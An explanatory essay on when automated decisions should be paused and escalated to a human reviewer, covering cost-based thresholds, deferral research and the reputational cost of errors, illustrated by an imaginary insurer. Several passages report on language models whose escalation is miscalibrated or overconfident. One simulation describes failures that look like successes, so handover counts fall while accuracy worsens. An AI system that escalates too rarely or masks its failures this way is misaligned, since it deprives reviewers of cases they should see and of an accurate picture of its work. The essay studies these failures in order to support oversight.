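# When an automated decision should be stopped and passed to a person: reputational cost, unmodelled effects and the loss of appeal

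## What it means to interrupt a decision and pass it to a person

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies now use software to make decisions that clerks and caseworkers used to make, such as whether to pay a claim, approve a loan, shortlist an applicant or close an account. An automated decision is a choice that software makes without a person deciding that case, and that has an effect outside the system. Interrupting a decision means holding it before it takes effect. Escalating it means passing the held decision to a reviewer, a person with the power to change it. A trigger is the condition that causes the interruption. An organisation has to choose its triggers in advance because nobody is there to notice an unusual case when the software decides.

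An organisation needs a rule for deciding which cases to pass to a person, because neither passing on every case nor passing on none works. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats continuous human oversight of every workflow as impractical at scale. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied how language models choose between acting on their own answer and asking a human. They point out that a system that fails to escalate when it is unsure spreads its errors at scale, while one that always escalates saves nobody any work.

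### One claim, from proposal to outcome

An imaginary insurer decides 100,000 claims a year automatically. Human review costs £20 per claim, so reviewing every claim would cost £2 million a year. The insurer's efficiency gain is the money, and the time, it saves by not having a person decide. Putting a wrong decision right costs £400, which covers reopening the file, correcting the payment and answering the complaint, but not any loss of trust.

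A householder claims for water damage after a pipe bursts. The software reads the file and proposes a refusal, because the policy excludes gradual leaks. Before the refusal letter goes out, the system checks the proposal against the insurer's triggers for human review. If none applies, it sends the letter. Otherwise it holds the refusal, keeps the claim open and passes the file to a reviewer. The reviewer can confirm the refusal, change it (to a part payment, say), or drop it and have the insurer start again, perhaps by asking for a plumber's report.

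Holding a decision and passing it on are separate acts. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a design for controlling AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. In this design, a pause suspends the action until some condition resolves, while an escalation sends the question to a higher authority and waits for the answer. A pause can end without anyone looking at the case, as when the missing invoice arrives and the claim proceeds. Tallam also allows the higher authority to be another, more privileged agent. This may be useful, but it gives no person the chance to change the outcome, so it is not escalation in the sense that matters for the householder.

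What the reviewer receives matters as much as the fact of the handover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) deals with software that writes and deploys code, but its list of what every flag should contain fits an insurance claim without much adjustment:

- who owns the decision, and what outcome is at stake
- the supporting evidence, the available options and a recommended action
- the reason automation cannot decide
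- what is currently on hold, and what event will set it going again

A reviewer who isn't told the reason for the hold has to guess what was odd about the burst pipe. The escalation also needs an owner, because without one, according to the same guide, it cannot end in a verdict that anyone is accountable for.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls it misleading to assume that a system will hand over to a person when it meets something strange. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for deferring to a human. As an example of what designers should build, the paper describes a welfare system that detects when income records don't match the income a claimant declared, alerts an official and, where necessary, transfers control. Without such a mechanism,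 the result is a missed escalation, a decision that should have gone to a reviewer but did not. Missed escalations are hard to find later because a wrong refusal that nobody reviewed looks like a right one in the insurer's records.

Human review can also fail. The EDPS paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the person must have the means to intervene, the information to judge the case, the authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. Organisations often meet these conditions only formally, and the evidence on what reviewers do in practice is much less reassuring than the procedure suggests.

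### Override, appeal and algorithmic resignation

Organisations can involve a person in other ways, which people often confuse with interruption. These differ from interruption mainly in timing. The EDPS paper describes the period when a system is running but its output has not yet taken effect as the critical window, because a human can still prevent the harm instead of repairing it.

In an override during operation, the system keeps acting while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. The safety driver in a self-driving test car has this job. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. An override depends on somebody noticing in time, whereas an interrupted decision waits until a person answers. An inattentive reviewer at the insurer therefore causes delay, which is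 still serious for someone with a flooded kitchen.

An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, and the affected person usually has to start it. Its value depends on reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and cheaply the organisation can undo the decision's effects. Tallam sorts an agent's actions into those the system can compensate for, those it can partly compensate for and those it cannot, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. A sent email is a standard example of an action nobody can undo. A refused insurance claim is partly reversible, because the insurer can pay in March what it should have paid in January, but the householder will already have spent much of the winter without the money.

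An organisation can also take the system out of the decision. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call this algorithmic resignation, which means deliberately limiting algorithmic assistance in favour of unaided human judgement. Its forms include permanent non-use and, at the mildest, a warning on the screen. Unlike "blanket" strategies that adopt or reject AI everywhere, their proposal is to withdraw the system selectively, depending on how well it performs, how expert the user is, and what professional norms and the law require. A law firm, for instance, might permit ChatGPT for internal research but bar it from dealings with clients.

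In practice, escalation and full resignation differ in what the person sees. In an escalation, the insurer's reviewer sees the proposed refusal and may accept it with too little scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. After a full resignation, the reviewer sees no proposal, but the insurer loses whatever help the system gave and pays for a decision made from scratch. The boundary is not sharp. Bhatt and Sargeant suggest withholding a system's uncertain predictions from its users, which amounts to an escalation with the proposal hidden.

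### Four kinds of trigger

Engineers usually start with low confidence as the trigger. The system estimates its chance of being right, and cases that fall below a threshold set by the organisation go to a person. For the invented insurer, the £20 and the £400 imply a threshold of 95%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds. When matching database records, the software accepts pairs that are very probably the same, rejects pairs that are clearly different, and sends the uncertain pairs in between to manual review. The paper proposes the same approach for fraud detection and medical scans.

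A high-stakes trigger is based on what could go wrong, regardless of how confident the system is. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and gives the example of an agent that needs approval for any payment above a predefined amount. The insurer might hold every claim over £10,000 for a person to review, even when the paperwork is straightforward.

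A listed category is cruder and easier to audit. The organisation lists types of decision that always go to a person, and the software only has to recognise the type. IMDA gives deleting a database as an example. The insurer might list any refusal that accuses a customer of fraud, including one over a £90 suitcase. A monetary limit would miss that case, so it helps to have a list as well.

The remaining trigger is a request by the person affected. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), guidance from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes "preemptive contestability", in which the organisation shows the person the preliminary decision and the data behind it, and gives them a clear way to point out mistakes before the decision becomes final. Its example is a motorist who was fined because a camera mistook the text on somebody else's t-shirt for the car's number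 plate. The photographs came with the fine, and the motorist telephoned and had it removed before paying. The fine had already gone out, so this was more a quick appeal than an interruption. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also lets people obtain human intervention in certain solely automated decisions, according to *The Contestability Gap* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co.

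A request for review can bring in facts the system never had. But it helps only people who read the notice, understand it and reply in time, and those whom a wrong refusal would hurt most may be the least likely to do so. An insurer that relied on requests alone would mainly review decisions about its most confident customers.

Every trigger also takes staff time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a percentage does not define an operating policy until someone has worked out how many cases people will have to review. At the insurer, a trigger that catches 1% of claims produces 1,000 reviews a year, or about four each working day, at a cost of £20,000.

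### Why confidence alone is not enough

The low-confidence trigger is not sufficient on its own, partly because it depends on calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals, hotel bookings and the moderation of online comments. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate, and compared that estimate with its real accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case (66%).

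The averages hid some large errors on particular types of case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan case and overestimated it by 27 on one type of online comment. An insurer that checked only the overall figure would conclude that its threshold was safe. None of the eight models is a current flagship, and newer ones may do better.

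The other obstacle, which better calibration would not remove, is that a confidence score concerns only the question the software was set, and that question can be the wrong one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, describes an automated system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the form's field for foot problems, an assessor visiting one applicant recorded none, because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was literally true, and the software could apply its rule to it without error or uncertainty. A human official would have seen the absurdity at once, but the software had no field for recording it, and no confidence threshold, however strict, would have stopped the case.

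*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes a routing rule that tests confidence, risk and the authority behind an answer separately, and automates a case only if it passes every test. A case that fails on risk is not automated, even if it scores 99% on confidence. This structure seems right, but it leaves open what the other tests should be.

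Suppose the insurer's software is 99% confident that the policy excludes the burst pipe, and its reading of the policy is correct. The householder may be one of several hundred whose pipes burst in the same cold week, with a local newspaper already asking questions. Refusing that many claims may change how other customers describe their leaks, or whether they renew. The refusal letter may also give no reason that the householder could answer. These concerns don't lower the software's confidence, but each is a reason for a person to review the claim before the insurer refuses it.

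### The three criteria

They correspond to three criteria for taking a decision out of the automatic stream:

1. A person should decide when the reputational cost that the organisation can expect from automating the decision exceeds the efficiency gain.
2. A person should decide when the organisation cannot simulate the decision's downstream effects before it takes effect.
3. A person should decide when automation would leave the people affected without an explanation or an appeal.

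The criterion on reputational cost protects the organisation. Reputational cost is the loss an organisation suffers, beyond fines, refunds and repairs, because others trust it less. The criterion on downstream effects mostly protects people outside the case, such as other policyholders, because the effects hardest to simulate are second-order effects, which arise from how other people or systems respond to a decision. The criterion on explanation and appeal protects the person the decision concerns by preserving contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed.

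The three reasons for passing a decision to a person (reputational cost, unmodelled effects and the loss of appeal) protect different parties, so none can replace the others. An insurer that considered only its reputation could refuse an isolated householder without giving reasons, because nobody else would hear of the case.

The three criteria also come from different fields. Weighing reputational loss against savings belongs to risk management. How to act when nobody can model the consequences is a problem in decision theory, and the claim to reasons and a hearing comes from administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. No standard text appears to combine them. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, Dhar (2016) complained that "we don't have any framework" for which decisions to delegate to algorithms, and proposed one based on risk. In *Operationalizing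 Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles into working systems. They found many mechanisms that monitor or document one part of a system, but few that connect what a running system detects to a person accountable for it.

Existing guidance contains parts of such a rule. Caetano and colleagues' questionnaire asks whether an organisation can detect unintended side effects and whether its decisions need to be explainable, but it is for deciding whether to build an AI system at all. An insurer that has already built one needs to know which of today's several hundred claims to hold.

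## When asking a person is worth the cost

The imaginary insurer pays £20 to review a claim and £400 to correct a wrong decision. It sets its 95% confidence threshold by weighing these two costs against each other.

### The threshold for a single decision

Let c be the cost of a review, L the cost of an error, and p the chance that the software is right about the claim in hand. If the insurer lets the software's decision take effect, it pays nothing when the decision is right and L when it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it passes the claim to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, it pays c and nothing more. Escalating is cheaper when c is smaller than (1 − p) × L, or in other words when:

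p < 1 − c/L

For the insurer, c/L is 20/400, or 0.05, so the threshold is 0.95. If a refusal has a 90% chance of being right, its expected error cost is £40, so a £20 review is worth paying for. At 98%, the expected error cost is £8, so the review is not worth paying for.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost, provided the estimates of p are accurate. An insurer that used 80% instead would let through a refusal with an 85% chance of being right, accepting an expected loss of £60 to save a £20 review. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a bank that pays £200 for a review and £4,000 for an error should also use 95%. If an error costs no more than a review, the threshold falls to zero and no decision is worth escalating.

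### When the reviewer can be wrong

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with chance q, and a reviewer's error costs as much as the software's, then escalating costs c + (1 − q) × L. The insurer should now escalate when:

p < q − c/L

With q at 0.97, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.92. Claims between those figures stay automatic because the improvement from a fallible reviewer is worth less than £20.

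Under this version of the rule, high stakes alone don't justify human review. Raising L shrinks c/L towards zero, but the threshold can never rise above q. If the software is right 98% of the time and the reviewers are right 97% of the time, the rule would leave even a £1 million claim to the software.

To see what the threshold is worth over a year, suppose the software is 99% likely to be right on 90,000 of the insurer's 100,000 claims and 80% likely to be right on the other 10,000. The reviewers are right 97% of the time on both groups.

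| Policy | Reviews | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides every claim | 0 | 2,900 | £1.16 million |
| Reviewers decide every claim | 100,000 | 3,000 | £3.2 million |
| Reviewers decide the 10,000 uncertain claims | 10,000 | 1,200 | £680,000 |

Reviewing every claim costs the most and produces the most errors, because the reviewers are less accurate than the software on the easy claims. But the result depends heavily on q. If the reviewers were right on only 85% of the uncertain claims, the threshold for those claims would fall to 80%, and reviewing them would gain the insurer nothing. The insurer therefore needs to know its reviewers' accuracy on the claims it would send them, because that accuracy may be much lower than their average.

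### From character recognition to learning to defer

The rule goes back to *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which dealt with machines that read printed characters. Poor printing or electrical noise could make a character hard to identify, so Chow let the machine reject it instead of guessing, assigned a weight to each possible outcome, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the best rejection rule and described how a machine's error rate depends on how often it rejects characters.

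Engineers call this the reject option. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the case of two possible labels with c at 0.2. The system gives the first label when that label's probability is above 0.8, gives the second when it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as 0.96. The insurer's software likewise doesn't need an exact p for every claim, as long as it puts each claim on the correct side of the threshold.

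In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. In ambiguity rejection, the system cannot tell the possible answers apart, as when a water stain could have come from a sudden burst or a slow leak. In novelty rejection, the case differs too much from the training data, as when a claim involves a type of heating system that the insurer has never covered. Software can give a wrong answer with high confidence on an unfamiliar claim, so it makes sense to check separately how closely the claim resembles past ones.

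The reject option penalises every rejection equally, regardless of who handles the rejected case or how well. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also takes account of the strengths and weaknesses of the person who will decide. Their example is software that detects melanoma but performs badly on an unpigmented form of the disease. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the software should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. They argue similarly that the software should defer less often on patients from a group against whom the doctor is biased. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, deferring in this way improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system. Madras and colleagues also proved that the reject option is the special case in which the decision-maker's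 expected loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors are equally serious and asking is free, the system should defer whenever p is no greater than q. They also allow for a charge for asking, which gives the insurer's rule. They recommend training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained alone is fitted to all the cases, including those the expert would handle well, whereas joint training lets it specialise in the cases where the expert is weak.

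### How language models choose between acting and asking

An organisation that uses a language model may let the model decide when to escalate a case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models this way, giving them a hint with each case about how predictable such cases were. For example, they might tell a model that a lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

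The thresholds ranged from 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more often than not even with a perfect hint. Neither size nor manufacturer predicted a model's threshold. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, and two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family differed by 25 percentage points.

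If the reviewer is perfect, the basic rule converts each threshold into a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review. A threshold of 53% suits an organisation whose errors cost slightly more than twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick's threshold of 92% suits one whose errors cost about twelve times as much. The insurer's errors cost twenty times as much as a review. The researchers had not told the models any costs at this stage, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But an organisation that lets the model set the threshold accepts a cost ratio that it didn't choose and probably doesn't know.

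The same researchers found overconfidence in most of their tests, which shifts the threshold further. They prove that a constant bias in a model's estimates moves the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If the insurer's software overstates its chance of being right by five points, a nominal threshold of 95% works like one of 90%. A claim that the software has a 91% chance of getting right then goes through unreviewed, at an expected cost of £36, when a perfect review would have cost £20. A model's estimate of its own accuracy also did not show how cautious it was. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97%, when the models' actual averages were between 75% and 80%, yet it was among the models that escalated most readily.

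The researchers then tried to correct the models' behaviour. They told the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which implies escalating when the chance of being right is below 75%. Separately, they let the models reason for longer before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
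|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B little unless it was also allowed to reason. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, possibly because users can't turn its reasoning off entirely. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini still made the higher-cost choice about one time in eight.

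Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked answers that showed three steps: reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result exceeded 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, a task not included in its training.

This success depended on the hint, which gave the model the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of four, where the choice is most sensitive to the exact figure, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model to apply the threshold but not to estimate p, so an insurer that fine-tuned a model this way would still need a reliable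 source for p.

The tests also count a prediction as right when it matches what people did. For a loan application, that means matching the lender's recorded decision, whether or not it was sound. A model could score well by repeating the lender's mistakes, and the threshold would not catch them.

### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

An obvious way to estimate p is to ask the model how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

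They graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, since an answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five of the fifteen did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models in the test, came last at 0.367. An insurer therefore can't assume that an upgrade will improve its confidence scores, and should measure them again each time it changes the model.

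A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, close to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini. Since the Brier score also rewards correct answers, the similar scores suggest that the volunteer was better at telling good answers from bad ones. But this was only one person, and trivia questions are very different from insurance claims. An organisation should therefore test stated confidence on its own past cases, where it already knows the right answers.

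### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent that handles a claim may read the policy, request the plumber's invoice, compare it with earlier claims and then propose a refusal. It could hand the claim over at any step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the threshold to tasks of this kind. Shaikh, an independent researcher, has a small language model hand over to a stronger one, but the same calculation applies to handing over to a person.

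At each step the system estimates the chance that its finished work will be right. Carrying on means paying for the remaining steps as well as risking an error, so an early handover saves some of that work. If n steps remain and each costs k, the system should hand over when its estimate falls below:

q − c/L + n × k/L

If the insurer's agent has ten steps left at £1 each, the extra term is 10/400, or 0.025, which raises the threshold from 0.92 to 0.945. The threshold is back at 0.92 by the last step.

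This formula compares handing over now with finishing the job alone, but it ignores the option of taking one more step and then deciding. The plumber's invoice may settle the question for £1. Shaikh accounts for this by working backwards from the last step, where there is nothing left to wait for, and calculating at each earlier step whether another piece of evidence is worth its cost.

In a simulation of 40,000 tasks, each with up to 40 steps, the weaker model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The simple formula set an opening threshold of about 83%, above the weaker model's starting chance of being right, so it handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step and reached 93.4% accuracy. Working backwards produced 96.0% accuracy at a lower cost and handed over 40% of the tasks. Its threshold stayed below 10% for nearly the whole task, then jumped to 75% at the end. Waiting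 worked better because each step cost little. When steps are expensive, the threshold can start high, and Shaikh retracts an earlier claim that it always rises.

The model penalizes only a wrong final answer, so a mistake along the way counts only if it makes that answer wrong. This suits an agent that is drafting a decision. But an agent that emails the customer at step three can't take the email back, so it should ask a person rather than wait for better evidence.

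Shaikh also shows that, at the simple threshold, poor calibration raises the cost per task by at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. An average gap of three percentage points could cost the insurer up to £12 a claim. Shaikh then altered the simulation so that some of the weaker model's failures produced the same signals as its successes. When 30% of them did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The rate of handovers also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the disguised failures looked safe, so a manager who watched only the number of handovers would have thought the system was improving.

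The test on real models was small, with 257 short programming tasks and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The smaller version solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger 80.9%. Handing tasks to the larger model partway through reached about 75% accuracy with 30.2% less computation than letting the smaller model finish every task before deciding. As Shaikh predicted, the system's estimate of its own success became more informative as the work went on. The test did not examine whether the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, and it used a fixed threshold, so only the simulation supports the gain from working backwards.

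The larger model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed, well below its overall rate. This incidental result may be the most useful one for an organisation choosing reviewers, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. People may know things that a second model doesn't, but an insurer that measures q on ordinary claims and applies it to difficult ones will probably set its threshold too high.

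Errors can also spread from one action to the next, as when an agent records the wrong date for a leak and later steps rely on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a harm per unreviewed action that starts at h and grows at a rate β as more actions go unreviewed. When h is below the cost of a review, c, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), if that is less than 1. With illustrative values of £20 for c, £6 for h and 1.5 for β, the share is 78%, so 22% of actions should be reviewed. If errors did not spread, reviewing any of these actions would cost more than the harm it prevented. Pricing each action separately can therefore lead to too little review.

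### What the rule leaves out

Calculating the threshold requires a monetary value for every cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat costs as known and fixed, although in practice the cost of an error or a review may be uncertain or vary with the context. The insurer's £400 leaves out any loss of trust, which the criterion on reputational cost is meant to include.

The rule also needs probabilities. The insurer can estimate p and q from past claims, but its records may not include a week with several hundred burst pipes, which it would need to estimate how other people would respond to the refusals. The criterion on downstream effects covers such decisions.

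Finally, the rule does not account for who bears the loss. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) apply a cost-based threshold to online content moderation. They price a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and an error at the business the company expects to lose when customers leave. This is a sensible way to run a moderation budget, but it counts the harm to a person whose post the system wrongly removes only if the company loses business over it.

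The same thing can happen at the insurer. Suppose only one in four wrongly refused customers complains, and the others cost the insurer nothing. The average cost of a wrong refusal then drops from £400 to £100 and the threshold drops from 92% to 77%, so the insurer has reason to review fewer claims when fewer customers complain.

Adding the householder's own losses to L would correct that bias, but it would not guarantee anyone a review. With q at 97%, a refusal that is 98% likely to be right stays automatic however large L is. One in fifty of those refusals is still wrong, and the criterion on explanation and appeal is meant to let the people refused find out why and object.

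## Reputational cost greater than the efficiency gain

The insurer's £400 figure for a wrong decision leaves out the reputational cost, such as business lost when customers read about the flooded kitchen in a newspaper and buy their next policy elsewhere. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), an analysis of reported AI incidents, describes a California law firm that had to pay a $31,000 legal penalty after submitting a brief with fabricated citations. That penalty doesn't include the firm's reputational cost, which would be any work it lost because clients no longer trusted its briefs.

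According to the National Law Review, 38% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, mention reputational risk from AI in their public filings, more than mention any other AI risk. The Conference Board, a business think tank that examined these filings, warns that a single AI lapse can quickly lead to lost customers, sceptical investors, regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits (quoted in Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*). But the filings record companies' concerns rather than their losses, so an organisation can't use them to weigh reputational cost against a saving of £2 million a year.

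### The expected cost of a scandal

The expected reputational cost of a group of decisions is the chance that an error among them becomes a public scandal, multiplied by the loss that would follow. Let W be the number of wrong decisions in a year, s the chance that any one of them becomes a scandal, and R the loss from a scandal. If the errors are independent of each other, the expected cost is:

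(1 − (1 − s)^W) × R

Suppose the insurer's software gets 1,000 of its 100,000 claims wrong, each error has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a scandal, and a scandal costs £10 million. The chance of getting through the year without one is 0.9995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one scandal and an expected cost of £3.9 million. Automation saves only £2 million, so the insurer should not automate all of these claims. (The formula counts the £10 million once, however many scandals there are. If each scandal did the full damage again, the expected cost would be £5 million.)

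The insurer has to do this calculation for a whole class of decisions, because a manager deciding whether to hold a single claim would reasonably treat the risk of a scandal as zero. A claim picked at random has a 1% chance of being wrong and so a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a scandal. If a scandal costs £10 million, the expected cost is £50 per claim, which is more than the £20 cost of a review.

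The public also reacts to patterns: one wrongly refused burst-pipe claim looks like a mistake, but 300 refusals caused by the same fault look like the way the insurer treats its customers. Software repeats its errors more consistently than clerks do, so the errors are less independent than the formula assumes. If most of the 1,000 errors come from a few faults, scandals may be less frequent than the formula implies, but each will involve more people and probably cost more.

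Treating all 100,000 claims as one class would also be a mistake, because some refusals are much more newsworthy than others. Examples are refusals that accuse a customer of fraud, follow a death, or reach several hundred households in the same cold week. Suppose a tenth of the claims carry 80% of the exposure, meaning the expected number of scandals. Reviewing only those 10,000 claims costs £200,000. The table compares five policies and leaves out the £400 corrections.

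| Policy | Cost of review | Chance of a scandal | Expected reputational cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | 39% | £3.9m | £3.9m |
| Review the exposed tenth, catch every error | £0.2m | 10% | £0.95m | £1.15m |
| Review the exposed tenth, catch half | £0.2m | 26% | £2.6m | £2.8m |
| Review every claim, catch every error | £2m | 0% | £0 | £2m |
| Review every claim, catch half | £2m | 22% | £2.2m | £4.2m |

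Reviewing the exposed tenth is the cheapest policy whether the reviewers catch every error or only half of them. Although the reputational cost of full automation exceeds its efficiency gain, reviewing everything with reviewers who miss half the errors costs even more than no review. The criterion should therefore require that the reputational cost review would prevent, rather than the total reputational cost, exceed the efficiency gain, because scandals that reviewers would miss don't justify paying for review.

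With that refinement, the insurer can apply the criterion to each class of claims separately. Automating the exposed tenth of claims saves £200,000, but human review would prevent between £1.3 million and £3 million of expected loss, so a person should decide them. The other 90,000 claims can stay automated as far as reputation is concerned, because automation saves £1.8 million and even perfect review would prevent less than £1 million of expected loss.

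### Estimating the loss from share prices

The £10 million is a made-up figure, and a real insurer would need evidence for its own. For companies with traded shares, researchers use event studies, which compare how the share price moved when bad news came out with how it would probably have moved otherwise. They convert the difference into money, subtract fines, compensation and other direct costs, and attribute the rest to lost reputation.

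Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, did this for American companies that federal authorities pursued for false accounting. Their sample had 585 companies and covered cases begun between 1978 and 2002. For each company they added up the abnormal share movements on every day that brought news of the case. Among the 384 companies with full data, the total loss averaged 38% of market value, which the researchers divided as follows:

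- 24.5% of the loss was a correction, because investors had been valuing the company on false figures
- 8.8% reflected fines and the settlement of investors' lawsuits
- the remaining 66.6% was lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and worse terms from suppliers and lenders

Karpoff and colleagues estimated that companies that published false accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damaged reputation as from legal penalties. But they calculated the reputational loss as what remained after subtracting other losses, so it includes managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which are closer to repairs than to lost trust. The insurer should not expect a loss on this scale from a wrongly refused claim, because it doesn't give investors a reason to doubt every number the company publishes, as false accounts do.

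A British study is closer to the insurer's situation. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines penalties that the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange imposed between 2001 and 2011. These regulators normally made one announcement at the end of a case, including the size of the penalty, so the share price reacted to everything at once, whereas American cases often emerge over years of rumours, investigations and lawsuits. Of the initial 341 cases, 40 remained after the study excluded those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked early, or coincided with other news.

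The study used about a year of earlier prices to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the market, then measured the departure from that pattern over three days around the announcement. On average, the companies lost 1.68% of their value. Fines accounted for 0.15% and compensation for 0.12%. The remaining 1.41% was attributed to reputation, which is about nine times the fines and about five times the fines and compensation together.

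The study doesn't support multiplying a fine by nine to estimate the reputational loss, such as £9 million for a £1 million fine. The ratio only compares two averages, and the size of the payment did not predict the size of the reputational loss. A share of the company's value is a better starting point. Where the misconduct harmed customers or investors, the reputational loss averaged 2.31% of the company's value, which would be £23 million for an insurer worth £1 billion. That is probably too high for one badly handled claim, since many of these cases involved mis-selling of financial products, and in one of them a subsidiary of Lloyds had to pay £140 million in compensation. The £10 million in the example would be 1% of the same insurer's value, which is no more than plausible.

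### Event studies of AI failures

Research on AI failures is newer and less settled. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that these failures reduced the companies' value. The losses were greater for small companies and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. If that order holds for insurance, investors would punish the insurer more for getting claims wrong than for treating some groups of customers unfairly.

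Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report an average loss of 21% at five American financial firms. With so few firms, one collapse could account for most of that average, so it would be unwise to use the 21% figure in a budget. They also found that the incidents reduced share prices across the financial industry by 0.13% over three days.

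*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint covering incidents from 2012 to 2022, gives a reason for caution about all these numbers. It adjusts for share prices becoming more volatile around an incident and for different companies' shares moving together. After these adjustments, it finds no statistically significant loss across the market, unlike earlier research. Similar corrections could shrink some of the AI results as well.

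Comparing an insurer's shares with its sector can also understate the loss. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a note from an economic consultancy, points out that news about AI often moves the shares of other companies too. Its example is an announcement by the AI developer Anthropic, after which shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. If investors suspected that every insurer used the same faulty software, shares across the sector would fall, and the first insurer's loss would look smaller by comparison.

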